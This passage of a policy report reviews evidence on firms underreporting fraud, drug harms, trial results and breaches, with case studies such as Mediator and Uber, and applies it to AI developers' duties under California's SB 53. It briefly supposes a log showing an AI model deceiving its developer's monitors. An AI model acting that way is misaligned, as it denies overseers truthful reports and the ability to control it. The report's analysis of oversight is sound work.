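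That contrast is not itself randomised, because officials chose at random whom to audit but not who earned a salary and who ran a shop. Shopkeepers may differ from nurses in their attitude to tax, and they may make more honest mistakes because their accounts are more complicated. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain a gap between 0.3% and 37%. The true gap may be wider, since auditors can miss cash that left no record.

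The randomised trials tested whether fear of getting caught makes people declare more income. People whom officials had audited declared substantially more self-reported income the following year than people they had not audited. Letters threatening an audit, sent to randomly chosen taxpayers in both groups, also raised self-reported income, and raised it more when they stated a higher chance of an audit.

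In the inequality for a firm deciding whether to report, p is the chance of exposure. The audits and the letters both raised p as taxpayers perceived it, while the fine stayed the same. This is some of the best evidence that people respond to p, although these were individuals with modest sums at stake. A threat of audit also has to be credible, and Danish officials had the power and staff to carry it out.

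### Making life easier for short sellers

Short sellers, who sell borrowed shares and hope to buy them back for less, investigate companies at their own expense and without the companies' consent. If fear of this scrutiny makes managers more honest, making short selling easier should lead to more honest accounts.

The SEC ran an experiment that seemed suited to testing this. Since 1938 a rule had restricted short selling while a share's price was falling. If the last sale was at $28.05 and buyers were offering $28, a short seller on the New York Stock Exchange had to wait for a buyer at $28.05. From May 2005 to July 2007 the SEC suspended such restrictions for 986 companies, chosen effectively at random, or about a third of the Russell 3000 index of large American companies.

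Fang, Huang and Karpoff (2016), in *Short Selling and Earnings Management*, found that managers of these pilot companies manipulated their earnings less. Their main measure was discretionary accruals, the part of a company's reported profit not matched by cash or explained by its sales and assets. These fell by about 1% of total assets relative to other companies, then returned to their old level when the pilot ended. Pilot companies also became less likely to narrowly beat their earnings targets, and more likely to be caught for frauds that began before the pilot.

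Black, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment*, doubt the accounting result and question how the pilot could have caused it. The old restriction typically delayed a trade by minutes, which hardly matters to an investor who has spent months investigating a company and plans to hold the position for months more. The study found no increase in the share of pilot companies' stock that investors had sold short, and no reliable fall in share prices. Managers did not seem worried either. Of 23 comments the SEC received from organisations about the proposed experiment, 20 were favourable, and no ordinary company wrote to object.

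Black and colleagues then estimated the effect on accruals again with a larger sample that followed the SEC's own selection rules. The effect was indistinguishable from zero, and in their preferred version it had the wrong sign. They could reproduce the original figure with Fang and colleagues' data and code, but it disappeared when they matched companies on profitability in the same year instead of the year before. They also drew 1,000 imaginary pilot groups at random, and the result varied by chance about twice as much as the original calculation had allowed.

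Only four of the 142 versions of the analysis gave a statistically significant effect, and all four were marginal. If the pilot had no effect, chance alone would produce about seven significant results in 142 independent tests, though this comparison is rough because the versions overlap heavily. Most of the estimates pointed in the direction that Fang and colleagues reported, so a small effect is possible, but the data can't confirm it. In *The Road to False Positives*, the same team warns that researchers keep wide discretion over samples and methods even when the experiment itself is random.

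Black and colleagues concentrated on accruals and did not re-examine the same article's finding about fraud detection. That finding may be right, but it is hard to see why short sellers would expose more fraud without taking larger positions. The pilot may also have affected companies outside it. *Potential Pilot Problems* (2019) reports that when the SEC lifted the restrictions for everyone in 2007, short sellers became more aggressive even in the pilot companies' shares, which were already exempt. A comparison of pilot companies with the rest would miss any effect that spread to both.

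The pilot was therefore a weak test of outside scrutiny. It shortened a delay that serious investigators could tolerate, but it did not change who knew the facts or who paid the people looking for them. Records of who exposed past frauds are better evidence on short sellers.

### Doctors who had no reason to hide anything

Unlike the factories and taxpayers, who saved money by misreporting, doctors who see a drug reaction usually gain nothing by concealing it, yet many never report one. In *An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions*, Figueiras, Herdeiro and colleagues (2006) tested whether teaching would help, in a trial covering all doctors in the National Health System in northern Portugal. They randomised by area because colleagues who work together share advice, and assigned areas with 1,388 doctors to the intervention. Between March and July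 2004, educators visited these doctors to explain what to report and why. The researchers then tracked reporting for 13 to 16 months.

Reports of drug reactions rose roughly tenfold in the visited areas compared with those that received no visits. The exact figure is uncertain because the researchers randomised a small number of areas rather than individual doctors, but an increase this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The effect was strongest in the first four months and weakened over the following year. The starting rate was very low, so even ten times as many reports could leave most reactions unreported.

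Nobody audited these doctors, paid them for accuracy or collected the same facts from someone else. Much of their failure to report must have come from not knowing what to report or not thinking to do so. A fine would have been a poor remedy and could have made doctors more reluctant to record a suspicion at all. Education works on people who are willing to report, but the effect of a single round wears off.

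### Applying the results to AI developers

Illinois's required audits will resemble those under Gujarat's old rules, because the developer will choose and pay the auditor. The fee can't depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The state could follow the Gujarat trial by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fund that developers pay into. The cost should be small for companies with over $500 million in revenue.

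Yearly random assignment would fit AI badly, however, because an auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems, whereas measuring a chimney's emissions takes a day or so. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor must first learn a client's books. They also note that reputation gives auditors better incentives in a market with few firms, but that in recent American history this has not been enough without regulatory oversight. AI auditors would also have few clients, so offending one could lose them a large part of their possible income.

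AI audits are also harder to repeat. Two engineers can sample the same chimney with the same instruments and compare the result with a legal limit. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities have no agreed limit, and the results can change with the wording of a question or the tools the tester gives the model. A second team could still rerun a random sample of the developer's tests on the same version of the model. This would catch invented or selectively reported results, but not incidents that nobody had written down.

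The Danish results help to separate the facts that outsiders can confirm from those they can't. A cloud company knows how much computing power a developer rents, and a website owner may notice an AI agent breaking into the site. These facts resemble wages, because someone else could report them. The results of internal tests, or a log that shows a model deceiving the company's monitors, resemble the shopkeeper's cash. SB 53 requires only the developer to report, so the state does not routinely receive matching reports even for the facts that others hold. We can infer little about AI companies from the 37% figure, because their lawyers and losses from exposure are very different from a Danish taxpayer's.

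A letter warning of a likely audit would have little force in California because the Office of Emergency Services can't inspect a developer's records. The Portuguese approach would be easier to copy. The office could teach hospitals, security researchers and companies that run AI agents what to report through its public portal, and repeat the lesson every few months. That might produce many more reports of incidents that outsiders see, but it would do little to increase reports of incidents inside a developer's systems.

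There are too few frontier developers for a randomised trial to settle how well audits and outside scrutiny work on them. In a trial of 473 factories, chance differences between the two groups largely cancel out, but in a trial of six developers, one unusually careless company would decide the result whichever group it was assigned to. That company might also account for most of the danger. Regulators could still run trials on larger groups, such as businesses that deploy AI agents or employees who might report a problem.

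## How much goes unreported, and which firms stay silent

The engineers in Gujarat could tell how much the auditors had left out because they had measured the same chimneys. Researchers who study hidden fraud, side effects or data breaches also need a benchmark, meaning a count of the same events that does not depend on the reports. With one, they can calculate the underreporting rate, the share of reportable events that never reach the authority:

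underreporting rate = 1 − (reported events ÷ events in the benchmark)

If investigators on hospital wards find 200 drug reactions and the regulator has received reports of 12 of them, the underreporting rate is 94%. Any error in the investigators' count changes this estimate. If they missed half of the reactions, the true rate is 97%. If drugs caused only half of the 200 cases, including all 12 that were reported, it is 88%.

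Like a count of compliant firms, the reporting rate ignores severity, so it counts a rash the same as a death. It therefore matters more whether the missing reports were more serious than those received than what the rate itself is.

### Accounting fraud after Arthur Andersen

A company that falsifies its accounts still files them, so no filing is missing from the SEC's database, and researchers have to estimate how many false filings are detected. The best-known estimate uses the downfall of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which in 2001 also audited about a fifth of large American listed companies. After Enron collapsed, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors. Those auditors, along with journalists and short sellers, searched the companies for fraud because they were afraid of missing the next scandal.

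Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. If Andersen's clients committed fraud as often as other companies, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it, then dividing the rate of exposed fraud at other companies by the rate at Andersen's clients gives the share of frauds that normally come to light. The published figures imply that auditors exposed fraud at about 7 of the 353 Andersen clients (2.0%) and 14 of the others (0.6%), which gives a share of 29%.

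Dyck and colleagues repeated the calculation with other measures of misconduct, and with companies below $750 million in assets:

| Measure of misconduct | Cases at large companies | Share normally detected, large companies | Share normally detected, smaller companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud exposed by an auditor | 21 | 29% | No data |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% | 42% |
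| Shareholder lawsuits for securities fraud | 63 | 47% | 29% |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 59 | 52% | 64% |

Their best estimate is that one fraud in three comes to light, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. It is based on the two measures that a new auditor is most likely to affect.

The estimate assumes that the scrutiny exposed everything, which is surely false, so the true share is probably lower than a third. It also assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, which has better support. Eight measures of misconduct from 1998 to 2000 gave no sign that they were worse, and by 2004–2006, when the scrutiny had faded, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Andersen's Houston office may have been an exception, but leaving out Texan companies barely changed the results. Other methods give very different answers, partly because they define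 misconduct differently. Dyck and colleagues cite a model by Anastasia Zakolyukina in which only 6% of accounting manipulation is detected.

In an average year from 1998 to 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that later came to light. If only one-third of frauds are detected, about 10% of large companies were committing one (7% to 14%), which is the main estimate. Using the 47% detection rate for the lawsuits would lower it to 7%. The frauds are all alleged because the companies settled before a court could rule on intent. The estimates also predate most of the effects of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on accounts and audits.

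The study does not show whether the hidden frauds were worse than the exposed ones. It uses two cost estimates from earlier research, 25% of a company's share value for a detected fraud and 11% for an undetected one. The higher figure is almost entirely the loss of reputation that follows exposure, while the lower one is the amount by which shares of companies with suspicious accounts lagged behind others over a year. The difference may therefore come from getting caught rather than from the size of the fraud.

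One in three is also a rough measured value for p, the chance of exposure if a firm stays silent. With p at one in three, the developer in the earlier deceptive-model example would gain by reporting only if the fine exceeded $90 million.

### Side effects that nobody passes on

A drug reaction can go unreported because the doctor or patient never tells anyone, or because the manufacturer hears of it and fails to tell the FDA.

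Most research on underreporting covers doctors and patients. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies that compared voluntary reports of adverse drug reactions with a fuller count, usually from monitoring in hospitals or general practices. The median underreporting rate was 94%, meaning half of the studies found a rate of 94% or more. Later papers tend to quote such figures as a maximum. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* gives "as high as 94%", and *Hospital Pharmacists' Perspectives on Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting* gives "up to 95%".

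Hazell and Shakir's median under-reporting rate was lower, at 85%, for studies of particular serious reactions. Doctors therefore seem to report serious reactions more often than mild ones, which would make the missing reports less serious on average. But reporting rates vary widely among serious reactions, and some are very low. According to the hospital review, over six years Canada's monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases (about 27) of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. In Australian research, doctors reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions in one group of 81 patients, but only 47.5% of life-threatening allergic reactions in another group of 80.

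The benchmarks are much less certain than these percentages suggest. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) studied two eye medicines on behalf of a drug company. It calculated voluntary reports per daily dose sold, but calculated reactions in a study that actively looked for them per dose used. Patients never use some of the doses sold, which makes voluntary reporting look worse than it is. Patients whom researchers question about symptoms will also mention mild stinging that no one would think to report, so some of the 94% probably consists of minor complaints that regulators don't need.

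The Portuguese trial of educational visits suggested that little of this underreporting is concealment. For evidence on firms that disclosure could hurt, we need to look at what manufacturers did with the reports they received.

### Deaths that manufacturers reported late

About 85% of adverse event reports go to the manufacturer first, according to *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews, 2015). In 2013 the FDA received only about 30,000 of 640,000 reports directly from patients and doctors. The agency therefore depends on companies to forward reports of serious and unexpected events within 15 days.

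*Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) checked whether drug companies reported these events to the FDA on time. It compared the date each company said it had received a report with the date the FDA received it, for more than 1.6 million reports from January 2004 to June 2014. According to Medical Xpress' *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA* (2015), 160,383 reports, or 9.94%, were late, and 40,464 of those involved a death.

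Companies were late in forwarding about 12% of reports involving a death, compared with 9% of the others. Andrews reports that they took 16 to 90 days to forward 6.4% of reports involving a death and 5.2% of the others. The gap was wider for delays of more than 90 days, which affected almost 6% of reports involving a death and 4% of the others.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a company may need longer to verify a death, although the rule allows no extra time for this. That could explain a delay of a few weeks but hardly one of more than three months. Marinovic thinks the figures understate the problem, because companies supply the receipt dates and can avoid the deadline by classing an event as not serious. The FDA has sent warning letters about both practices.

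This is good evidence that companies were slower to report worse news, but the effect was moderate, since about seven in eight reports of deaths arrived on time. The study also has no benchmark for reports that never arrived, so a company that hid a death completely would look more punctual than one that reported it four months late.

### Trial results that sponsors never posted

Clinical trials have the most exact benchmark, because a public registry lists the trials whether or not their results appear. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of certain trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. A rule that took effect in 2017 clarified which trials the law covers, and the first results under it were due in January 2018.

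DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, found 4,209 trials with results due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of them (40.9%) and had posted them, on time or late, for 2,686 (63.8%). The other 1,523 had no posted results. That is, if anything, an undercount, because unregistered trials don't appear in the data and DeVito and colleagues excluded trials whose status was unclear.

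Drug and device companies did better than sponsors with no product to sell. After adjustment for other differences between trials, their odds of posting results on time were about three times those of universities, hospitals and other non-government sponsors. US government trials did worst, with 31.4% on time. Sponsors that ran many trials did far better than those that ran few. A large company probably has staff whose job is to meet such deadlines, while a university researcher who has moved on to another project does not. However, once a trial was overdue, it was more likely to stay unreported if its sponsor was a company. That would fit companies deliberately withholding a minority of results, but DeVito and colleagues did not examine what the missing trials had found, so we can't say whether those results were worse than the reported ones.

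The law allows the FDA to fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day, so a trial two years overdue could cost its sponsor over $7.3 million. DeVito and colleagues saw no sign that the agency had ever acted, and it sent its first formal notice of non-compliance only in April 2021. An earlier audit, *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (2015), found that sponsors had posted results for 13.4% of trials within a year and 38.3% at any time. Some of the apparent improvement since then may come from the clearer definition of which trials count. The share posted on time had stopped rising by July 2018. DeVito and colleagues have since kept a public tracker that lists each sponsor's overdue trials.

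### Cyber-attacks that firms kept quiet

In July 2022 FBI agents secretly gained access to the control panel of Hive, a gang that encrypted organisations' files and demanded a ransom to unlock them. For seven months they could see whom the gang attacked, including victims who did not call the police. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, told a press conference that only about 20% of the victims had reported to law enforcement, according to Rev's *Attorney General Merrick Garland Makes Ransomware Announcement Transcript* (2023). Most of the victims were American schools, hospitals and other critical infrastructure organisations, according to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023).

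The gang's own records are an unusually good benchmark, but Wray did not explain how the FBI arrived at 20%. The U.S. Department of Justice counted victims in over 80 countries, and some may have told their local police. Others may have seen no reason to report once the FBI had offered them a decryption key. Reporting to the FBI is also separate from the notice that breach laws require, so a hospital could have written to its patients and still be counted among the 80% that did not report. Wray did not say whether those victims had suffered more than the ones that did.

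*Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) covers 276 attacks on American listed companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases the company had disclosed the attack by the time outsiders discovered it. In 47 cases the company had known for at least two days and kept quiet until someone else, such as a customer or the hackers, revealed the attack. The companies described the other 86 as immaterial.

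The table compares disclosed attacks with withheld ones. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference between the two groups.

| | Disclosed attacks | Withheld attacks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price around the news, about three days | −0.33% | −1.47% | 0.04 |
| Severity score, 0 to 10 | 4.32 | 4.92 | 0.09 |
| Damage the company later reported, as share of market value | 0.62% | 1.81% | 0.11 |
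| Analysts who followed the company | 14.1 | 9.9 | 0.02 |
| Average market value | $48 billion | $27 billion | 0.08 |

Over the following month the gap in share prices widened, with falls of 0.72% after disclosed attacks and 3.56% after withheld ones. Every measure suggests that the withheld attacks were worse, but part of the larger fall in share prices may have come from investors reacting to the company hiding the attack. The damage figures avoid that problem but exist for only 19 disclosed and 13 withheld attacks.

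The 47 cases also include only attacks that somebody exposed. Severe attacks may be easier to spot, because criminals use the stolen cards and customers complain, so the attacks that nobody discovered may have been milder. But the theft of trade secrets leaves no such signs, and the loss can be very large. Amir and colleagues provide the most direct evidence available that firms hide their worse incidents. Their evidence also casts doubt on the common finding that breaches cost companies little, since earlier studies relied almost entirely on attacks that the companies had disclosed.

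The silent firms were smaller, had fewer analysts covering them and had reported more weaknesses in their accounting controls. Their managers were harder for shareholders to remove. Most of this fits the theory that firms report when they expect someone to find out. State breach laws may matter too. Companies incorporated in states that required notice to the attorney general withheld 11.8% of attacks, compared with 19.0% for other companies. But the lower figure is based on six withheld attacks, and the breach law that applies generally depends on where the customers live, not where the company is incorporated.

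Amir and colleagues also used Dye's model to estimate how suspicious investors must be before managers disclose an attack. In the model, managers disclose any loss smaller than the discount that investors already apply to a silent company. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and that discount, the discount is twice their average, or 1.44%. It also equals the probability that investors assign to a hidden attack, multiplied by the average loss from a withheld one, 3.56%. Dividing 1.44 by 3.56 gives a probability of about 40%. Other assumptions and measures of damage give estimates from 20% to 69%, so the result supports only the rough conclusion that managers in this sample seem to have kept quiet until investors were already fairly suspicious.

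### How a database with most cases missing can still reveal a dangerous drug

Even if 94% of drug reactions go unreported, regulators can spot a problem with a drug without knowing how many people it has harmed. They compare the mix of reports for that drug with the mix for all the others. If liver failure makes up 5% of the reports on a new drug and 0.5% of the reports on other drugs, the ratio is 10, which is high enough to warrant an investigation. A common rule of thumb is to flag a drug when the ratio is at least 2 and there are at least three reports of the reaction.

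As long as the missing reports are spread evenly, they cancel out of this ratio. Suppose patients on the new drug suffer 2,000 reactions, including 100 cases of liver failure:

| What reaches the regulator | Reports on the new drug | Liver failure | Share | Ratio to other drugs (0.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reaction | 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 10 |
| 6% of reactions, spread evenly | 120 | 6 | 5% | 10 |
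| The same, but the maker withholds five liver reports | 115 | 1 | 0.9% | 1.7 |

Which reports are missing matters far more than how many. In the bottom row, the manufacturer has hidden the danger by withholding five reports, which raises the underreporting rate for its drug only from 94% to 94.25%, a change that no study of underreporting could detect.

*Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* describes voluntary reports as useful for detecting rare and unexpected reactions that trials may miss. For example, toxic epidermal necrolysis is so rare, and so often caused by a medicine, that a few reports naming the same new drug would raise suspicion even if doctors had reported only 4% of cases.

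Doctors' reports are a poor way to detect side effects that are also common illnesses. Suppose a painkiller raises the number of heart attacks among its users from 10 to 15 per 1,000 each year. The drug causes a third of these heart attacks, but each one looks like any other, so the doctor has no reason to report it. Reporting can then be close to zero for the harm that matters most. Finding the extra five heart attacks takes a controlled trial, or medical records covering many thousands of patients.

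Publicity can also distort the ratio in the other direction, because doctors who have read about a suspected danger will report more cases of it. The ratio cannot measure a patient's risk, because the database does not record how many people took the drug without harm.

AI incident reports will have little of this protection. Thousands of doctors and patients can report a drug reaction, and they have no common interest in hiding it. Often only the AI developer knows about an incident inside its systems, and few developers are large enough to come under most of SB 53's duties. If one of them withholds its reports, the others' reports can't reveal the gap. A handful of incidents a year is also too few to compare ratios, so officials will have to judge each report by itself. California has no benchmark for estimating how many reports are missing. The nearest equivalent to Hive's control panel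 would be the developer's own logs, which Cal OES can't inspect.

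## How concealed fraud, drug harms and breaches came to light

When a firm withholds a report, the problem stays hidden until someone else reveals it. Past scandals give some idea of who reveals such problems, how long it takes and whether the duty to report helped.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced who first revealed each fraud reported at a large American company between 1996 and 2004, a little over 200 cases. In their 2007 working paper, employees exposed 19% of the cases, industry regulators (such as the officials who supervise drug companies or power markets) 16%, journalists and auditors 14% each, and the SEC 6%. No group, including short sellers, exposed as much as a fifth. The published version changed some of these shares by a few points.

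People with an explicit mandate to catch fraud exposed only 35% of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and slightly more than half afterwards. People who came across the facts while doing other jobs exposed much of the rest.

Access to information explains part of this pattern, since employees see what outside investors can't. But speaking up usually hurts their careers. Among those whose names became known, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change. Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud* (2010) quotes the article's two exceptions to the generally weak incentives to expose fraud: journalists who break large stories, and employees who can sue under the False Claims Act. That federal law lets a person with evidence that a company cheated the government sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered.

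In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no accompanying rise in frivolous suits. The comparison is not an experiment, and healthcare differs in other ways, such as how many of its staff have professional duties to patients. Still, it is hard to attribute a threefold difference to such factors alone.

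Congress extended rewards to securities fraud in 2010, and by September 2024 the SEC had paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion. That total doesn't show how many of the frauds would have come out anyway. In 2022, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee measured the programme's effect more directly by comparing companies whose employees had become eligible for rewards with companies whose employees could already claim them under state laws. They estimated that the programme cut the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22%. The AI reporting laws protect some whistleblowers but don't offer rewards.

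### What exposure costs

Exposed fraud costs companies far more in lost reputation than in legal penalties. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 companies that the SEC had pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. The loss of reputation, which they measured as the fall in expected future earnings as customers, lenders and investors became warier, was more than 7.5 times as large.

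According to the University of Washington, a company that has inflated its market value by a dollar loses that dollar when this is exposed and, on average, another $3.08, of which $0.36 is legal penalties and $2.71 is lost reputation. A company that had inflated its value by $100 million would therefore lose about $408 million, of which only $36 million would be penalties.

In the inequality for a firm deciding whether to report, D is therefore much larger than the fine F, at least when the firm has deceived its investors. But in 2005 Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that companies caught breaking environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so little or none of the loss came from damaged reputation. A firm whose product endangers strangers may resemble a polluter more than a company that lied to its shareholders.

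### What exposed cases leave out

All this evidence comes from misconduct that somebody exposed. If one fraud in three comes to light, as the Andersen study estimated, then 100 known cases imply 300 frauds, and employees who revealed 19 of the known cases revealed about 6% of the total. The 200 hidden frauds probably include many in which no employee understood what was happening and no regulator was looking. The known cases therefore make second reporters look more common than they are.

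The same bias can make disclosure rules look worse than they are. A company that reports a dangerous side effect within the fifteen-day deadline, or drops a fraud because its auditor would notice, leaves no scandal to study. The four cases below can show how a rule worked or failed in firms that kept quiet, but not how often firms keep quiet.

### Mediator

The French company Servier began selling Mediator (benfluorex) in 1976 as a medicine for diabetics with weight problems. Doctors also prescribed it widely as an appetite suppressant. Benfluorex is chemically similar to the fenfluramines, appetite suppressants that their makers withdrew in 1997 because they damaged heart valves.

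According to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2023), Servier knew that Mediator suppressed appetite, if only weakly, and hid this from the time it applied to sell the drug. It also hid from doctors and patients the similarities in how the body processes benfluorex and the fenfluramines. The court held that Servier should at least have warned the drug agency, doctors and patients about pulmonary arterial hypertension (dangerously high pressure in the arteries of the lungs) from 1995, and about valve damage from 1997 at the latest. It should also have recommended limits on the drug's use. Servier kept selling Mediator until 2009.

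The warnings came from doctors instead. In 1999 a cardiologist in Marseille reported a case of valve disease in a patient on Mediator, but the report had little effect. In 2007 Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, began warning about the drug. She and her colleagues compared patients who had unexplained valve damage with similar patients who did not, and found that far more of the first group had taken Mediator. The national health insurer then searched its records of about a million diabetics and found that those on Mediator were hospitalized with leaking valves roughly three times as often as the others. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Mediator Servier débouté par la Cour de cassation* mentions that the epidemiologist Catherine Hill had also tried to alert the agency early in the affair.

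Estimates of the deaths range from at least 500 (BusinessWorld) to as many as 1,800 (The Malaysian Insight, *French pharma firm ordered to pay millions over deadly diabetes drug*, 2023). In December 2023 the appeal court convicted Servier of aggravated deception, involuntary manslaughter and injury, fraud, and obtaining its licences dishonestly. It fined six Servier companies €9.2 million in total and ordered them to repay €415.6 million to health insurers. Jean-Philippe Seta, the group's former second-in-command, received a four-year sentence, three of them suspended and one to be served at home with an electronic tag. Servier said it would take the case to France's highest court.

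The duty to inform the agency did almost nothing to reveal the danger, but it later gave the judges a specific obligation that Servier had breached. They treated the original 1974 authorisation and every renewal up to 2007 as obtained by fraud, and the health insurers' payments as obtained by deceit. Servier had to repay about 45 times as much as it was fined.

The agency was also at fault. A court convicted it of involuntary manslaughter and injury in 2021. It paid its fine at once and did not appeal, according to *Procès en appel du Médiator* (2023), published by the agency under its present name, ANSM. *Mediator° trial appeal*, in the independent French drug journal *Prescrire*, criticises the many health professionals and policy makers who had trusted Servier too much. If the agency had been more sceptical, the report from Marseille might have been enough.

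### GlaxoSmithKline and Avandia

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold Avandia, another diabetes drug, and had to send the FDA regular reports on the drug's safety. Between 2001 and 2007 it left data from several studies out of these reports, including two studies it had begun because European regulators were worried about the drug's effects on the heart.

The public learned of the heart risk from Steven Nissen, a cardiologist in Cleveland. In May 2007 he and the statistician Kathy Wolski combined the results of 42 trials and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on Avandia than on other treatments or a placebo. Many of the trials had never appeared in a journal, but Nissen could read the results because GSK had posted them online. The company had agreed to do this in 2004 to settle a New York lawsuit over hidden data on a different drug, its antidepressant Paxil.

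Nissen's figure was uncertain, with a plausible range from 3% to 98%. GSK's own analysis had also suggested an increased risk, and the FDA had received it in 2006 without warning the public. The FDA restricted Avandia in 2010, then lifted the restrictions in 2013 after experts re-examined a large trial and found no clear increase in heart attacks. The missing data may therefore have hidden no serious harm.

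In July 2012 the US Department of Justice announced that GSK would plead guilty to one count of failing to report safety data on Avandia and two counts of misbranding its antidepressants Paxil and Wellbutrin. The Avandia offence was the incomplete report, so prosecutors did not have to prove that the drug had injured anyone. That would have been very hard, since diabetics often have heart attacks without taking the drug.

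GSK paid $3 billion, $1 billion of it to settle the criminal charges. About $243 million of the criminal fine was for Avandia, roughly one month of the drug's peak sales. BioCentury's *GSK finalizes $3B settlement for federal probes* (2012) reports that all three charges were misdemeanours and that the roughly $2 billion civil part also covered misleading statements about Avandia's safety. Former employees had sued under the False Claims Act over GSK's marketing, and the settlement made 2012 a record year for recoveries under that law, according to AJMC's *Glaxo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion in Fraud Settlement* (2012).

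### Roche's unread reports

In May 2012 British inspectors visited the Swiss drug company Roche under a routine European programme that checks how companies handle safety reports. During the inspection Roche identified some 80,000 reports from a support programme for American patients that nobody had checked for suspected side effects. They included 15,161 reports of deaths, according to the European Medicines Agency. Drug Discovery News reported in *EMA acts on alleged deficiencies in Roche's reporting of medicines safety* that some of the 80,000 reports dated back to 1997.

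Wise (2012), in *European drug agency criticises Roche for failing to report adverse reactions*, explains that European rules required Roche to enter the adverse reaction reports in its global safety database, but it had not done so. The drugs came from its American subsidiary Genentech, which makes cancer treatments, so many of the patients may have died of their disease. The European agency saw no evidence of harm to patients, and the patients' own doctors may have reported some of the cases to regulators. Roche admitted that it had not fully complied with the regulations.

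That October the European Medicines Agency (2012) opened an infringement procedure covering 19 of Roche's medicines. More than a year later, RAPS (2013), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that officials had found further unreported events but would not withdraw any of the products.

The rule mattered more here than in the other three cases. Roche was obliged to run a system for evaluating reports, so inspectors could ask to see the system and compare it with what the company had received. They could do this without a whistleblower, an injured patient or any suspicion that a particular drug was dangerous. Nothing in the public account suggests that Roche was deliberately hiding a danger, although some of the reports had gone unread for 15 years. It is doubtful that the same visit would have caught a company that was hiding one, because inspectors rely partly on records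 that the company shows them.

### Uber's second breach

In 2014 a hacker found an Uber password that an employee had accidentally posted online, and used it to copy the names and licence numbers of about 50,000 drivers. Uber told the drivers, the states and the FTC, which began an investigation. In May 2015 the FTC demanded details of "any Breach or suspected breach" up to the day Uber finished complying with the demand, not only the 2014 one.

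Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor who had become Uber's chief security officer, testified to the FTC on November 4, 2016 about how the company protected data. Ten days later, hackers emailed him to say they had copied an Uber database. They had got in much as a hacker had in 2014, and had taken data on 57 million users, including about 600,000 drivers' licence numbers. Uber's security team established most of this within about a day, according to the US Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California's *Non-Prosecution Agreement*, in which Uber accepted the facts.

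Uber now had to notify hundreds of thousands of drivers under state law and answer the FTC under the 2015 demand. Sullivan told one of his staff, "This can't get out." Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which rewarded researchers for reporting security flaws and usually paid at most $10,000. In return the hackers signed a non-disclosure agreement stating that they had taken no data. One of Uber's lawyers testified that he told Sullivan this was false, and that Sullivan replied that the wording would stay.

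Uber's other lawyers, who knew nothing of the breach, told the FTC in December that the company had encrypted all its new database backups since 2014. But the stolen backup was newer than that and unencrypted. The following April, the lawyers asked the FTC to close its investigation, and in August 2017 the agency announced a proposed settlement that did not mention the second breach.

The breach came to light because Uber changed its chief executive. Travis Kalanick, who had known of the agreement with the hackers, stepped down in June 2017. When his successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, asked for a briefing, Sullivan sent him a summary that left out the theft of the data. Uber investigated further, and on November 21 it fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach. No customer, auditor or official had discovered it, and the only outsiders who knew were the hackers, whom Uber had paid to keep quiet. Uber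 was a private company, so it had no public shareholders to inform.

Uber had reported a breach that affected 50,000 drivers but hid one that affected twelve times as many. The timing of the larger breach probably mattered more than its size, because reporting it would have contradicted what Uber was telling the FTC. The company also expected to keep the breach hidden, and it did so for a year.

In 2018 Uber paid $148 million, or about $2.60 for each user affected, to settle claims by all 50 states and the District of Columbia that it had failed to report the breach promptly (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Healey Leads Multistate Coalition in Reaching $148 Million Settlement With Uber*, 2018). The FTC revised its own settlement with Uber to require the company to report future breaches directly to the agency. Federal prosecutors agreed not to charge Uber, citing, among other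 reasons, the new management's decision to disclose the breach.

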